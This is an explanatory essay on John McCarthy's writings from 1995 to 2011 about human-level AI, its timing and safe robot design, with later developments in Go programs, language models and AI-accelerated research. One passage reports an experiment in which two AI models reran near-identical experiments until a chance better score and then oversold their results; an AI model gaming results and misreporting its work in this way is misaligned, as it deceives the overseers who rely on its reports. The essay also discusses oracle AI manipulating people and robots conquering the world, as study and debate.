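# John McCarthy's late writings on human-level AI, its timing and the design of safe robots (1995 to 2011)

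## The writings, and what McCarthy meant by human-level AI

John McCarthy was an American computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence (AI) and was one of its founders. He led the writing of the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College, and in 1958 he began work on Lisp, which soon became the preferred programming language of AI research. Late in 1958 he presented "Programs with Common Sense" at a conference in Teddington, England. The paper proposed a program that would take in statements about everyday matters in a formal language and reason from them. In *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Nilsson (2012) traces most of McCarthy's later research at Stanford University to that idea. McCarthy retired in January 2001, according to Stanford Engineering's *John McCarthy*. He continued to write as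 an emeritus professor and died in October 2011.

From the mid-1990s he used his Stanford website to publish papers, drafts, slides and a short story about where the field was going. He expected machines to reach human-level intelligence but declined to say when, and he advised designers against giving robots human-like emotions. The main texts are these:

- *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), a technical paper for a workshop at Oxford, which he kept revising until July 2002.
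- *From Here to Human-Level AI*, the basis of an invited talk in November 1996. *John McCarthy's Home Page* dates the text to August of that year, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed a version, *From here to human-level AI* (2007), eleven years later.
- *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for laymen, usually known as his FAQ. He began it in November 1996 and last revised it in November 2007.
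- *The Robot and the Baby* (2004), a short story about a household robot, which he began in February 2001.
- A manifesto on the future of AI, in the 2005 anniversary issue of *AI Magazine*.
- The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), the transcript of an interview that Nilsson conducted that September.

McCarthy revised his files for years, so a file's date may not show when he wrote a given passage. The FAQ, for example, is dated November 2007 but still names the most popular AI textbook of 1997.

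### Intelligence as a set of mechanisms

In the FAQ, McCarthy defined AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", and intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Neither definition mentions the brain. He thought researchers could learn from watching people, but most of them studied the problems that the world presents to intelligence, and they were free to use methods that no human uses. He did not consider his definition of intelligence solid, because nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures should count as intelligent.

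McCarthy took intelligence to consist of many mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood well enough to program. He therefore rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a machine was intelligent. A program could perform very impressively if its task required only well-understood mechanisms, and he was content to call such a program "somewhat intelligent". He contrasted computers with people, citing a conjecture by the psychologist Arthur Jensen that all normal humans have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantities, which McCarthy took to be such things as speed and memory. Computers had plenty of speed and memory but lacked mechanisms, so a program might have abilities that children develop only in their teens and still lack some that every two-year-old has. His rule of thumb, which he usually illustrated with chess programs, was that if people do better than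 computers at a task, or computers need enormous amounts of calculation to keep up, the programmers have not understood the mechanism the task requires.

McCarthy's goal for the whole field was human-level AI, meaning programs that match people at solving problems and achieving goals in the world. Such programs would not have to imitate people. He held that a machine was certainly intelligent if it passed Alan Turing's test, in which it tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. But he thought an intelligent machine might fail the test because it didn't know enough about people.

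### Logical AI and the penguin

McCarthy's own approach to human-level AI was logical AI. The program represents general knowledge about the world, the facts of its present situation and its goals as sentences of mathematical logic. It chooses an action by inferring that the action suits those goals. People can then improve the program by giving it new information, without rewriting it.

Ordinary logic has a property that gets in the way. It is monotonic: if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when one adds more. Everyday reasoning does not behave like this. Someone who hears of a bird infers that it can fly, and takes the inference back on hearing that it is a penguin. McCarthy called such reasoning nonmonotonic, and from the late 1970s he worked on a way of formalizing it, circumscription, whose principle is to assume no more exceptions than the facts force on one.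 In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) applied it to the birds. The first three sentences run as follows:

1. Anything that is not abnormal in respect 1 does not fly.
2. Birds are abnormal in respect 1.
3. Birds that are not abnormal in respect 2 fly.

Deduction alone cannot show from these that any bird flies, because every bird might be abnormal in respect 2. Circumscription adds a further condition. Let A stand for the three sentences together and Ab for the abnormal cases:

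∀Ab′ ∀flies′ [ A(Ab′, flies′) → ¬(Ab′ < Ab) ]

In words, no other way of making the sentences true has a smaller set of abnormal cases. Now it follows that the things that fly are exactly the birds. Add two more sentences, that penguins are abnormal in respect 2 and that penguins not abnormal in respect 3 do not fly, and the same procedure yields a different result:

flies(x) ↔ bird(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x)

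The earlier conclusion has gone, though nobody touched the earlier sentences.

McCarthy acknowledged that reasoning of this kind can go wrong when an important fact is missing. *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (McCarthy, 2006), a draft for a philosophy handbook, gives the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated the age of the earth from the rate at which it would have cooled. He arrived at 98 million years and later at 20 to 40 million. On McCarthy's account, Kelvin's arithmetic was right, but he had assumed that he knew of every source of heat, and radioactivity was still undiscovered. McCarthy argued that science, like daily life, cannot do without such assumptions.

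### The barometer problem

Much successful work avoids the difficulty by having a person decide beforehand what to take into account. McCarthy called this a bounded informatic situation. An astronomer computes a comet's path from Newtonian gravity and leaves out the gas escaping from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, the astronomer makes a new theory. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, did better than practicing doctors within its limits. Its vocabulary covered bacteria, symptoms and treatments but had no terms for patients, death or events in time, so nobody could tell it that the last patient with these symptoms had died.

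People have no outside designer to widen their vocabulary. They live in what McCarthy called the common sense informatic situation, where the known facts are incomplete and there is no fixed list of the facts that may matter. His favorite illustration came from an article in a physics journal about marking an exam. The question asked how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The intended answer is to read the air pressure in millimeters of mercury at ground level and on the roof, then scale up the difference by how many times denser mercury is than air. That factor is roughly 11,000, so each millimeter of difference corresponds to about eleven meters of height.

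McCarthy listed six other answers. One can drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, rappel down the wall using it as a measuring rod, or lower it on a string and measure the string. One can also offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height, or ignore it, count the stories and multiply by ten feet.

To grade the first of these answers, a program would need Galileo's law, s = ½gt², but the law is useless without the knowledge that buildings have roofs, that people can get onto them and that a dropped object will fall clear of the wall. The shadow answer requires some geometry and the knowledge that shadows change length during the day. The janitor answer depends on what janitors know and what people will do for a gift, and involves almost no physics. Counting stories depends on the habits of builders. A longer list of answers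 would not solve the problem, because a programmer who had foreseen all six would still have missed the student who telephones the architect.

The ordinary exam candidate nevertheless chooses the pressure method immediately. McCarthy explained this as a nonmonotonic step in which the candidate infers from the physics-course setting that only the conventional use of the instrument is relevant, and so moves from the open situation into a bounded one. A program might do the same by circumscribing a predicate "relevant", though he added that formalizing relevance in a useful way "promises to be difficult".

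### What was missing

*From Here to Human-Level AI* is largely a list of what nobody yet knew how to do. Its main entries are:

- Representing common sense knowledge, above all knowledge of what actions and other events bring about.
- Elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in a new fact about a problem without starting again, such as that one of the missionaries in the old river-crossing puzzle can walk on water.
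- Contexts, so that a program can reason about the setting in which a statement holds: Holmes is a detective in the stories and a judge in American legal history.
- Introspection, for instance a program's noticing that its memory does not contain the answer and that it must look elsewhere.
- Action, including how to say what an event changes without listing everything it leaves alone, and how to avoid spelling out every precondition (a travel agent does not remind customers to wear clothes).
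- Heuristics, meaning advice to a reasoning program about which lines are worth pursuing. McCarthy had promised this in his Teddington paper and conceded that in almost forty years nobody had made a start.

McCarthy argued that any approach would face these problems, and that the neural networks he knew of were too primitive to have encountered them yet. This is plausible for elaboration tolerance, since anything that acts in the world will encounter facts its makers did not foresee. It is less obvious for contexts, where part of the problem comes from the logical formalism itself. McCarthy partly conceded this when he doubted that a human-level program would have a separate structure for each item.

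It annoyed McCarthy that so few colleagues were working on the list. He wrote that because progress had been slow and there was a demand to exploit existing results, many of them had redefined AI in ways that left humans to do part of the work of a human-level program. In his terms, they had settled for the bounded situation. On his home page he said that a 1984 paper had already made this complaint, and he supposed that the redefinition was inadvertent. In the abstract of a later talk, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* (McCarthy, 1998), he added that taking such redefinitions seriously held back students in particular. He saw some value in narrower programs such as Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion. But Deep Blue's language could not even express the facts that it was a chess program and that it looked at far more irrelevant moves than a human does. Its designers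 had seen no need for it to express them.

### Learning instead of logic

Machine learning researchers could draw a different lesson from the barometer. If nobody can list the relevant knowledge in advance, writing it down sentence by sentence seems the wrong way to start. A system that adjusts itself to examples needs no hand-written logic and may pick up regularities that no programmer would think to state. McCarthy's own remarks give this view some support. He granted that humans do not seem to use logic as their basic internal representation. He also recalled testing Cyc, Douglas Lenat's huge hand-built collection of common sense facts, on planning a dinner. It included the fact that a dinner requires a table and silverware, but not that one table is enough while every diner needs silverware. In *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, printed in the same magazine issue as McCarthy's manifesto,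 Mackworth (2005) recalled that early AI had attacked and excluded neural networks, pattern recognition and even probability theory, and he welcomed a broader field.

McCarthy expected the learning approach to succeed eventually and spoke of a race, but he objected to starting from nothing. In *The Well-Designed Child*, slides for a talk, McCarthy (2007) bet that a blank-slate machine would take very long to infer that there are three-dimensional objects. He cited experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke on two-month-old babies. The babies watched one object pass behind a screen and another emerge, timed as if the first had struck it. When the experimenters removed the screen, the babies looked longer at a version in which the first object stopped short and the second moved off anyway. McCarthy concluded that babies have innate expectations about how things move, and wanted robots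 to have them too. This is a good argument for building in knowledge, but hardly one for expressing it in logic, because by his own account babies' innate knowledge came from evolution, which did not involve writing sentences.

He also objected to what the programs learned. At Imperial College London on August 31, 2006, he told students that most machine learning research had dealt with classifying appearances, according to *The elephant in the dark* (2006), a journalist's account of the talk. A robot has to infer the object behind the appearance. To pick up an object, it must locate the object and represent its shape, so telling one picture from another is not enough.

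A year later he made the point to Nilsson using a problem devised by Ernest Davis of New York University. Two people are planning a birthday present for a third, who must not find out. They should not discuss the present in front of that person or leave it lying about, and both precautions rest on a general notion of keeping something secret. McCarthy said that no learning program would learn about secrecy from experience. With enough preparation by its designers, a program might arrive at a linear function that estimated the probability that a particular thing was secret, but this would only distinguish secret things from others and would not be the concept of secrecy.

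He prefaced this by admitting that he did not know much about the techniques and had looked only at what they produced. The admission matters because his objection rests on a general principle, stated in the FAQ, that programs can learn only what their formalisms can represent. By that principle, a program that can only weigh a handful of features cannot learn secrecy, but one with richer means of representation might. McCarthy saw promise in one such method, inductive logic programming, in which a program learns logical sentences from examples.

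## When human-level AI would come: new ideas or faster computers

McCarthy had doubts about existing programs, but he still thought human-level AI was achievable. In his 2004 slides he asked, "Will we ever reach human level AI?" and answered, "Sure." He considered it a difficult scientific problem, like many that scientists had already solved, but he would not say when they would solve it.

### Five years or five hundred

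McCarthy's *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), a set of written answers for an interview, already contains his forecast. When people asked how long human-level intelligence would take, he could "only say between 5 and 500 years". He added that it had taken a hundred years to get from Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, published in 1866, to the genetic code, the rules by which DNA specifies proteins. Mendel could not have scheduled that work, because most of the concepts in it did not exist yet. McCarthy thought AI was in a similar state, with conceptual problems that nobody had formulated.

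He was more willing to give dates for advances that needed no new concepts. In the same answers, he expected programs that sort cases into categories, and industrial robots with vision, to become economically important in five to ten years. He doubted that household robot servants would arrive in less than fifty years.

McCarthy wrote in the FAQ that most AI researchers believed fundamental new ideas were required, "and therefore it cannot be predicted" when human-level intelligence will come. In the abstract of the 2007 journal paper, he repeated the range of five to five hundred years and added that he would be inclined to bet on the 21st century. He told Nilsson the same year that nobody knows when somebody will come up with a new idea. When Nilsson asked how many areas of common sense, such as secrecy, researchers would have to formalize before they made progress toward common sense in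 general, McCarthy said 20.

In July 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Five of the original participants attended. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would not reach that level. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination, while Ray Solomonoff believed really smart machines were not far off.

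A range of 5 to 500 years may sound like no forecast at all, but it has some content. The following calculation is an illustration and not McCarthy's own, since he attached no probabilities to the range. Suppose one spreads the chance evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time, so that a wait of 5 to 50 years is as likely as a wait of 50 to 500. The probability of success within t years, for t between 5 and 500, is then

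P(t) = ln(t/5) / ln(500/5)

The midpoint is 50 years. Counting from 2007, about 29% of the probability falls by 2026 and about 63% before 2100, which fits his bet on this century. Spreading the probability evenly over calendar years would put only about 18% before 2100, too little to justify that bet.

McCarthy gave the same range in 1987, 2004 and 2007, although the early part of the 1987 range had passed by then. He acknowledged important progress over those years but evidently did not think it showed how much was left.

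### Kurzweil's extrapolation

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil thought a much better estimate was possible. At the Dartmouth conference he said people could be confident that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years, but many of those present disagreed. He had published his reasons in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The computing power a dollar could buy had grown exponentially for about a century, through several changes of technology, so he expected the growth to outlast the silicon chip. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that a thousand dollars would buy this much by around 2020.

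Speed alone does not make a computer intelligent, but Kurzweil argued that engineers would be able to copy the brain's methods because brain scanning was also improving exponentially. He thought those methods could not be unmanageably complex, since the genome that specifies the brain holds a fairly modest amount of information. He predicted that a machine would pass Turing's test in 2029.

One can also make the case without appealing to the brain. Researchers test ideas by running them. Cheaper computing lets them try more ideas, and some ideas that fail on a slow machine will succeed on a fast one. If so, the trend in hardware gives some indication of when the missing ideas will turn up, and McCarthy's "therefore" does not follow.

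McCarthy rejected the extrapolation. In the 2004 slides, he took Kurzweil to be claiming that AI performance doubles every two years, and denied it. He also asked whether another factor of 1,000 in computer speed, more Cyc axioms of the same kind, or bigger neural nets would be enough, and answered "No." In the Computer History Museum interview, he said that he had read the chapter on AI in Kurzweil's book and found no sufficient basis for its short-term optimism, because it was not technical and consisted mainly of references to demonstrations. He said that success might come soon, but that if it did, it would not be due to Kurzweil. This is a fair criticism of the chapter, but Kurzweil made his case about computing power and the brain elsewhere in the book, and McCarthy did not discuss that case with Nilsson.

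McCarthy's nearest reply to it is in the FAQ, where he gave the opinion that machines built 30 years earlier were already fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". He revised the FAQ over eleven years, so the remark could refer to any time from 1966 to 1977. The fastest machines of that period were comparable to the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976, which could perform at most about 160 million arithmetic operations per second, some 60 million times slower than Kurzweil's figure for the brain. McCarthy offered no argument in the FAQ for so large a disagreement, though his opinion fits his rule of thumb about heavy calculation. The claim is also hard to test, because repeated failures to write the program could not refute it, although success would confirm it.

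### The fate of the Go test

In his 2005 manifesto, McCarthy named two things that programs could not yet do: play Go at master level and learn science from the Internet. Programs have since done both.

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs "scandalous" and attributed it to their inability to divide a position into parts, analyze each part separately and then consider how the parts interact, as human players do. Chess programs also look at the position as a whole, but they make up for this with calculation, which did not work in Go. In 2004 he blamed the state of research on spatial parallelism, the division of a situation into parts that lie side by side, which had hardly started.

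The first big advance came in 2006, from a different method. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program judges a move by playing out many quick, partly random games from it, and plays out more games from the moves that do well. This brought programs up to the level of strong amateurs. AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, added two neural networks, one to propose promising moves and the other to estimate which side would win. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from human games and then had it play against itself. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, used no human games. After three days of self-play it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

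Go needed new ideas, as McCarthy had expected, but AlphaGo was not programmed with the one he was looking for, which was to divide the board into parts. It also relied less on search than Deep Blue had, as McCarthy had always wanted programs to do. The version that played Fan Hui could use 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, but it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had at chess, because its neural networks selected the ones worth examining.

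McCarthy's diagnosis may still have been partly right. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one of the top Go programs. He slowly encircled a large group of its stones while playing elsewhere as a distraction, and the program did not detect the danger until too late. Researchers had found the trick by training another program to look for weaknesses. By McCarthy's rule, the failure meant that the programmers had missed a mechanism.

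### Learning by reading

According to the FAQ, programs of the time did not "understand language well enough to learn much" from reading. In 2004 McCarthy wondered what designers would have to build into an AI system before it could learn from books. They turned out to need to build in much less than he supposed.

A large language model is a neural network trained to estimate the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. After each estimate, it adjusts its numerical weights according to its error. Its designers repeat this over an enormous quantity of writing. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network in which each word can draw directly on any earlier word in the passage, and which trains efficiently on many chips at once. OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. Its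 designers did not give it a grammar, a list of facts about dinners or the fact that three-dimensional objects exist.

AI systems took a little longer to do well in science. In November 2023, researchers published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly even with web access, while people who had or were working toward doctorates in the subject answered 65% correctly. The best system using OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 77% on a selected subset of the questions, compared with about 70% for experts recruited by OpenAI.

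Answering examination questions is a narrow test of whether a program has learned a science, but programs have also begun to do scientific work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI found in late 2026 that its agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) finished 46% of a set of AI research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

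McCarthy would have had one good complaint about language models, which is that they learn from far more text than people do. A person who read eight hours a day for seventy years would read roughly three billion words, and GPT-3 was trained on more than seventy times as many. A child needs nothing like this much text. By McCarthy's standard, the designers of language models understand rather little about how people learn from reading.

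### How much was due to computation

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which a Cray-1 would have needed some 60 million years to perform. A speculative estimate from outside Anthropic for training Mythos, its 2026 model, is 10²⁷ operations, roughly in line with the longer trend.

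Methods improved as well. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. They concluded that growth in computation had contributed even more to the overall improvement than better methods had. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain from methods to the switch to transformers, and found that a transformer's advantage over an older kind of network increases with scale. On a small enough computer, transformers would therefore have seemed to be only a minor improvement.

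McCarthy was probably right that just enlarging the neural nets of 2004 would not have been enough. But he treated hardware as close to irrelevant, and the ideas that worked do so only with a great deal of it. He conceded that neural approaches "may also work", though in 2004 he said that they would "have to take a more general approach". Someone may still find a program that does as much on a 1970s machine, and the steady fall in the computation required is a small step in that direction. Kurzweil was right to watch computing power but wrong about where the software would come from. Engineers got it by training networks on text and on the results of the networks' own attempts, with little help from brain scans.

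More recent progress gives somewhat more weight to new methods. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. This training method was new, but it also uses a lot of computation, and the timing is only weak evidence that it caused the speedup. Epoch AI also cautions, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, that there may not have been the same speedup on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

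### Bootstrapping

In the FAQ, McCarthy considered whether an AI system might raise itself to higher and higher intelligence by thinking about AI. He thought so, but added that AI had not yet reached a level "at which this process can begin", and he did not say what that level was. The question matters for his forecast as well as for safety. If AI systems can supply the missing ideas, then the supply of ideas depends partly on the supply of computers, which makes waiting for new ideas less different from waiting for computers.

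The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which they estimated had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

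METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If this is right, AI is helping people to improve AI faster, which is a weak form of bootstrapping. The process McCarthy described, in which the system does the thinking, has not begun. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life".

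The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He adds that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People who follow the subject full time can evidently misjudge it a year ahead, which gives some support to McCarthy's reluctance to give dates.

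Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated", meaning roughly twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra also noted that if the acceleration compounds, it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year, though only by naive extrapolation. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the way, but its details on bottlenecks are redacted.

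Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's own AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

Seven weeks later, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He meant that AI systems help researchers design, tune and debug their successors, and he did not claim that the process runs without people. His statement seems to conflict with the earlier one, but they could both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory could come to depend on AI for its progress and still move no faster than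 before. The October report is better evidence of pace, though, because Kavukcuoglu was giving an opinion about causes.

OpenAI's figures suggest that AI helps more with checking on training runs than with writing complex code for running models. Its agents succeeded at 79% of the first kind of task and about a quarter of the second. Neither kind requires a new idea in McCarthy's sense.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI that tested whether AI models could invent a new training technique. The researchers chose a recent paper that introduced a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave two models that had never seen the paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each and no Internet access, and asked each to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing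 one. Sol achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement after the researchers allowed for its slower training, apparently by adapting methods it already knew, and Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both oversold their results in their write-ups.

Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better but still did not match its results, so making the idea work was difficult as well as having it. This is one experiment on one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that the models scored far better than those of a year earlier would have. The experiment is more informative about McCarthy's question than a count of finished tasks, because the models had to find a technique that was new to them, though human researchers had already found one.

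## Whether robots would be dangerous: emotions, wants and subgoals

In *Robots* (McCarthy, 1972), a general article, McCarthy listed six unsolved problems. One was how to be sure that intelligent robots would "behave nicely" and not "get notions of conquering the world", either for themselves or for people who might like to conquer it. He said much less about this danger in his later writings for the public.

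### The critics he answered

In the FAQ, McCarthy named three people who said AI was a bad idea. The philosopher John Searle called the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine incoherent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said AI was impossible, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the idea obscene, anti-human and immoral. McCarthy also mentioned people who concluded from its slow progress that AI could not succeed, and investors whose companies had gone bankrupt. He did not mention anyone who feared that machines would take control.

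He argued with several of these critics at length. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, and concluded that running a program is not understanding. McCarthy replied that Searle had confused the man with the process he was carrying out, which might understand Chinese even though the man did not. The physicist Roger Penrose argued against AI from theorems showing that no algorithm can solve every problem in certain parts of mathematics. McCarthy answered in the FAQ that people can't guarantee that they will solve every such problem either. Reviewing Penrose's second book on the subject, McCarthy (1995) added that he had no objection to new physics but did not think AI needed it. Weizenbaum objected on moral grounds, and in a 1976 review McCarthy called his book moralistic and incoherent. Most of these opponents doubted that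 AI could work, which may be why McCarthy put more effort into defending its feasibility than its safety.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species (Joy, 2000, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*). McCarthy named Joy in *What Futures Shall We Make?*, a page on his website, but only to dispute that progress was accelerating. He thought daily life had changed slowly since the Second World War, and that apart from the microwave oven nothing recent compared with the telephone, the car or the washing machine, though he conceded that this left out the Internet. He did not respond to Joy's warning about robots there or in the FAQ, but he may have done so in the Internet discussion groups where he often wrote. Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's Laboratory for Computer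 Science, replied to Joy that faster machines would not necessarily be smarter, and that people should wait to see whether anything more than imagination supported the claim of danger (Foresight Institute, *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*).

In slides for a lecture, *The Sustainability of Material Progress* (McCarthy, 2006), McCarthy listed threats to humanity: asteroids, climate change, a halt in the Gulf Stream, a "super disease", terrorism and nuclear war, which he considered the worst. He left out AI, though others had already put it on such lists. Bostrom (2002), for example, named machine intelligence in *Existential Risks* among the technologies that might decide whether humanity had a future. The omission is weak evidence of what McCarthy thought, since the lecture was mainly about energy, food and water. He called himself an extreme optimist, meaning someone who believes the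 world will probably survive even if it doesn't take his advice. In *Progress and Its Sustainability*, he wrote that humanity would probably avoid the menaces it faced. He suspected that some expectations of doom were psychological or religious, and that people who held them would respond to reassuring studies by thinking up more menaces.

### Emotions as chemical gates

McCarthy came closest to an answer in the 1995 paper on robot consciousness, where he gave designers some advice. The blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reproduces the passage. In it he argued against Sloman and Croucher's *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), which traced emotions to the interaction of motives with beliefs and perceptions. In that account, a new motive, or the real or imagined frustration of an old one, can disturb what the mind was doing to serve its other motives. Sloman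 restated the argument in *Emotions* (1990), a message to an Internet discussion group. An intelligent agent has limited resources and many changing motives, and it lives in a world it largely cannot predict. The mechanisms it needs to cope with this can "incidentally" produce emotional states.

McCarthy's reply started from the claim that people reason mainly with the ideas they are conscious of at the moment. Much reasoning is nonmonotonic, so someone may reach a conclusion that one more idea would have prevented. Emotions influence thought by changing which ideas become conscious. Anger, for example, brings up ideas about its target and about ways of attacking it. McCarthy thought hormones did this by opening gates in the brain to whole classes of beliefs at once, and that humans had inherited the mechanism from animals, for which it was a good design.

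McCarthy's example was a paranoid man who believes that the CIA is following him and influencing him with radio waves. Medication can make these ideas go away, but they may return if he stops taking it. The man's blood chemistry cannot contain a theory about the CIA, so it presumably controls his access to ideas of threats stored in his brain. McCarthy concluded that a robot would have such a mechanism only if somebody made a special effort to build one.

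He had held the general view for years. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979), he wrote that a Martian or a machine would need an intellect much like ours because it would face similar problems, but that human motives seemed to have many accidental features. Intelligent behavior did not require love or hate, though programmers could probably supply them. The philosopher Margaret Boden later argued in *Robot says: Whatever* that computers cannot have needs or desires at all, a stronger view that McCarthy did not share. In *Todd Moody's Zombies* (McCarthy, 1997), he wrote that robots will work well with few or no human emotional qualities, "if that is how we choose to build them".

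The gating argument shows that intelligence does not require hormones, which Sloman would have granted. He accepted that nausea and other characteristically human feelings would need a body or a simulation of one, but he claimed that excitement about a mathematical discovery, and sorrow when it fails, could occur in an almost bodiless mind with the right organization. McCarthy's own designs came close to having that organization. *Notes on Self-Awareness* (McCarthy, 2004) gives the example of a man who is driving to work, realizes that he needs cigarettes and stops at a shop. A program with this kind of self-awareness needs a way for one process to interrupt another, which is much of what Sloman was describing. McCarthy also wrote in these notes that it would probably be worthwhile to give robots lasting structures like human hopes and fears. He was right that robots need not be built to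 panic, but he did not show that a robot could do without every state that Sloman would call an emotion.

### Rules for goals and subgoals

McCarthy concluded from this account that designers should not let ideas enter a robot's consciousness in an uncontrolled way. He thought they could easily make a robot panic by storing its level of fear as a number and letting that number influence which sentences entered its short-term memory, but he advised against doing so. If a robot was to react against people it considered harmful, he wanted the reaction included among its goals, so that the robot could weigh it against the others. This rule would allow robots to act against people, but only after deliberation. McCarthy pointed out that people give each other similar advice about reacting rationally to danger and insult.

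He also warned against copying what happens to subgoals in people. Children learn ideas of good and bad to please their parents, and these ideas can become independent of the wish to please. A robot should never let a subgoal come to dominate the larger goal that gave rise to it. (A further rule, against robots that attract sympathy or dislike, became the starting point of his story.)

The rule about subgoals has a drawback that McCarthy did not discuss. People generally approve when a child stays honest after no longer wanting to please its parents, because parents can be wrong or absent. A robot whose scruples always remained subordinate to its main goal would be only as good as that goal, so its designers would have to get the goal right.

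### Asking only for consequences

*The Robot and the Baby* also contains a rule for users, which McCarthy called "the 1990s principle" and which begins, "Never ask an AI system what to do." Users should instead ask about the consequences of each possible action, and then choose. In the story, the head of the company that makes the robots follows this rule when an owner sues. His AI system describes 43 possible actions, one of which appeals to him. The description of that action includes an estimate that 82% of the people he consults will tell him to fight the lawsuit.

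Several researchers have since proposed AI that only answers questions. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool" AI that would work like Google Maps, which computes and displays a route but does not drive the car. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined a confined "oracle" that would only answer questions. They thought it safer than a machine free to act but still dangerous, because it could manipulate people through its answers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. It could also check the actions of systems that do have goals.

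McCarthy's principle leaves the final choice to a person, but the machine must still select which of an action's endless consequences are worth reporting. This is the barometer problem again, since nobody can list beforehand everything that may matter. When there are millions of possible actions instead of 43, the system that draws up the shortlist makes most of the decision. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, as the 82% figure might if the company published it.

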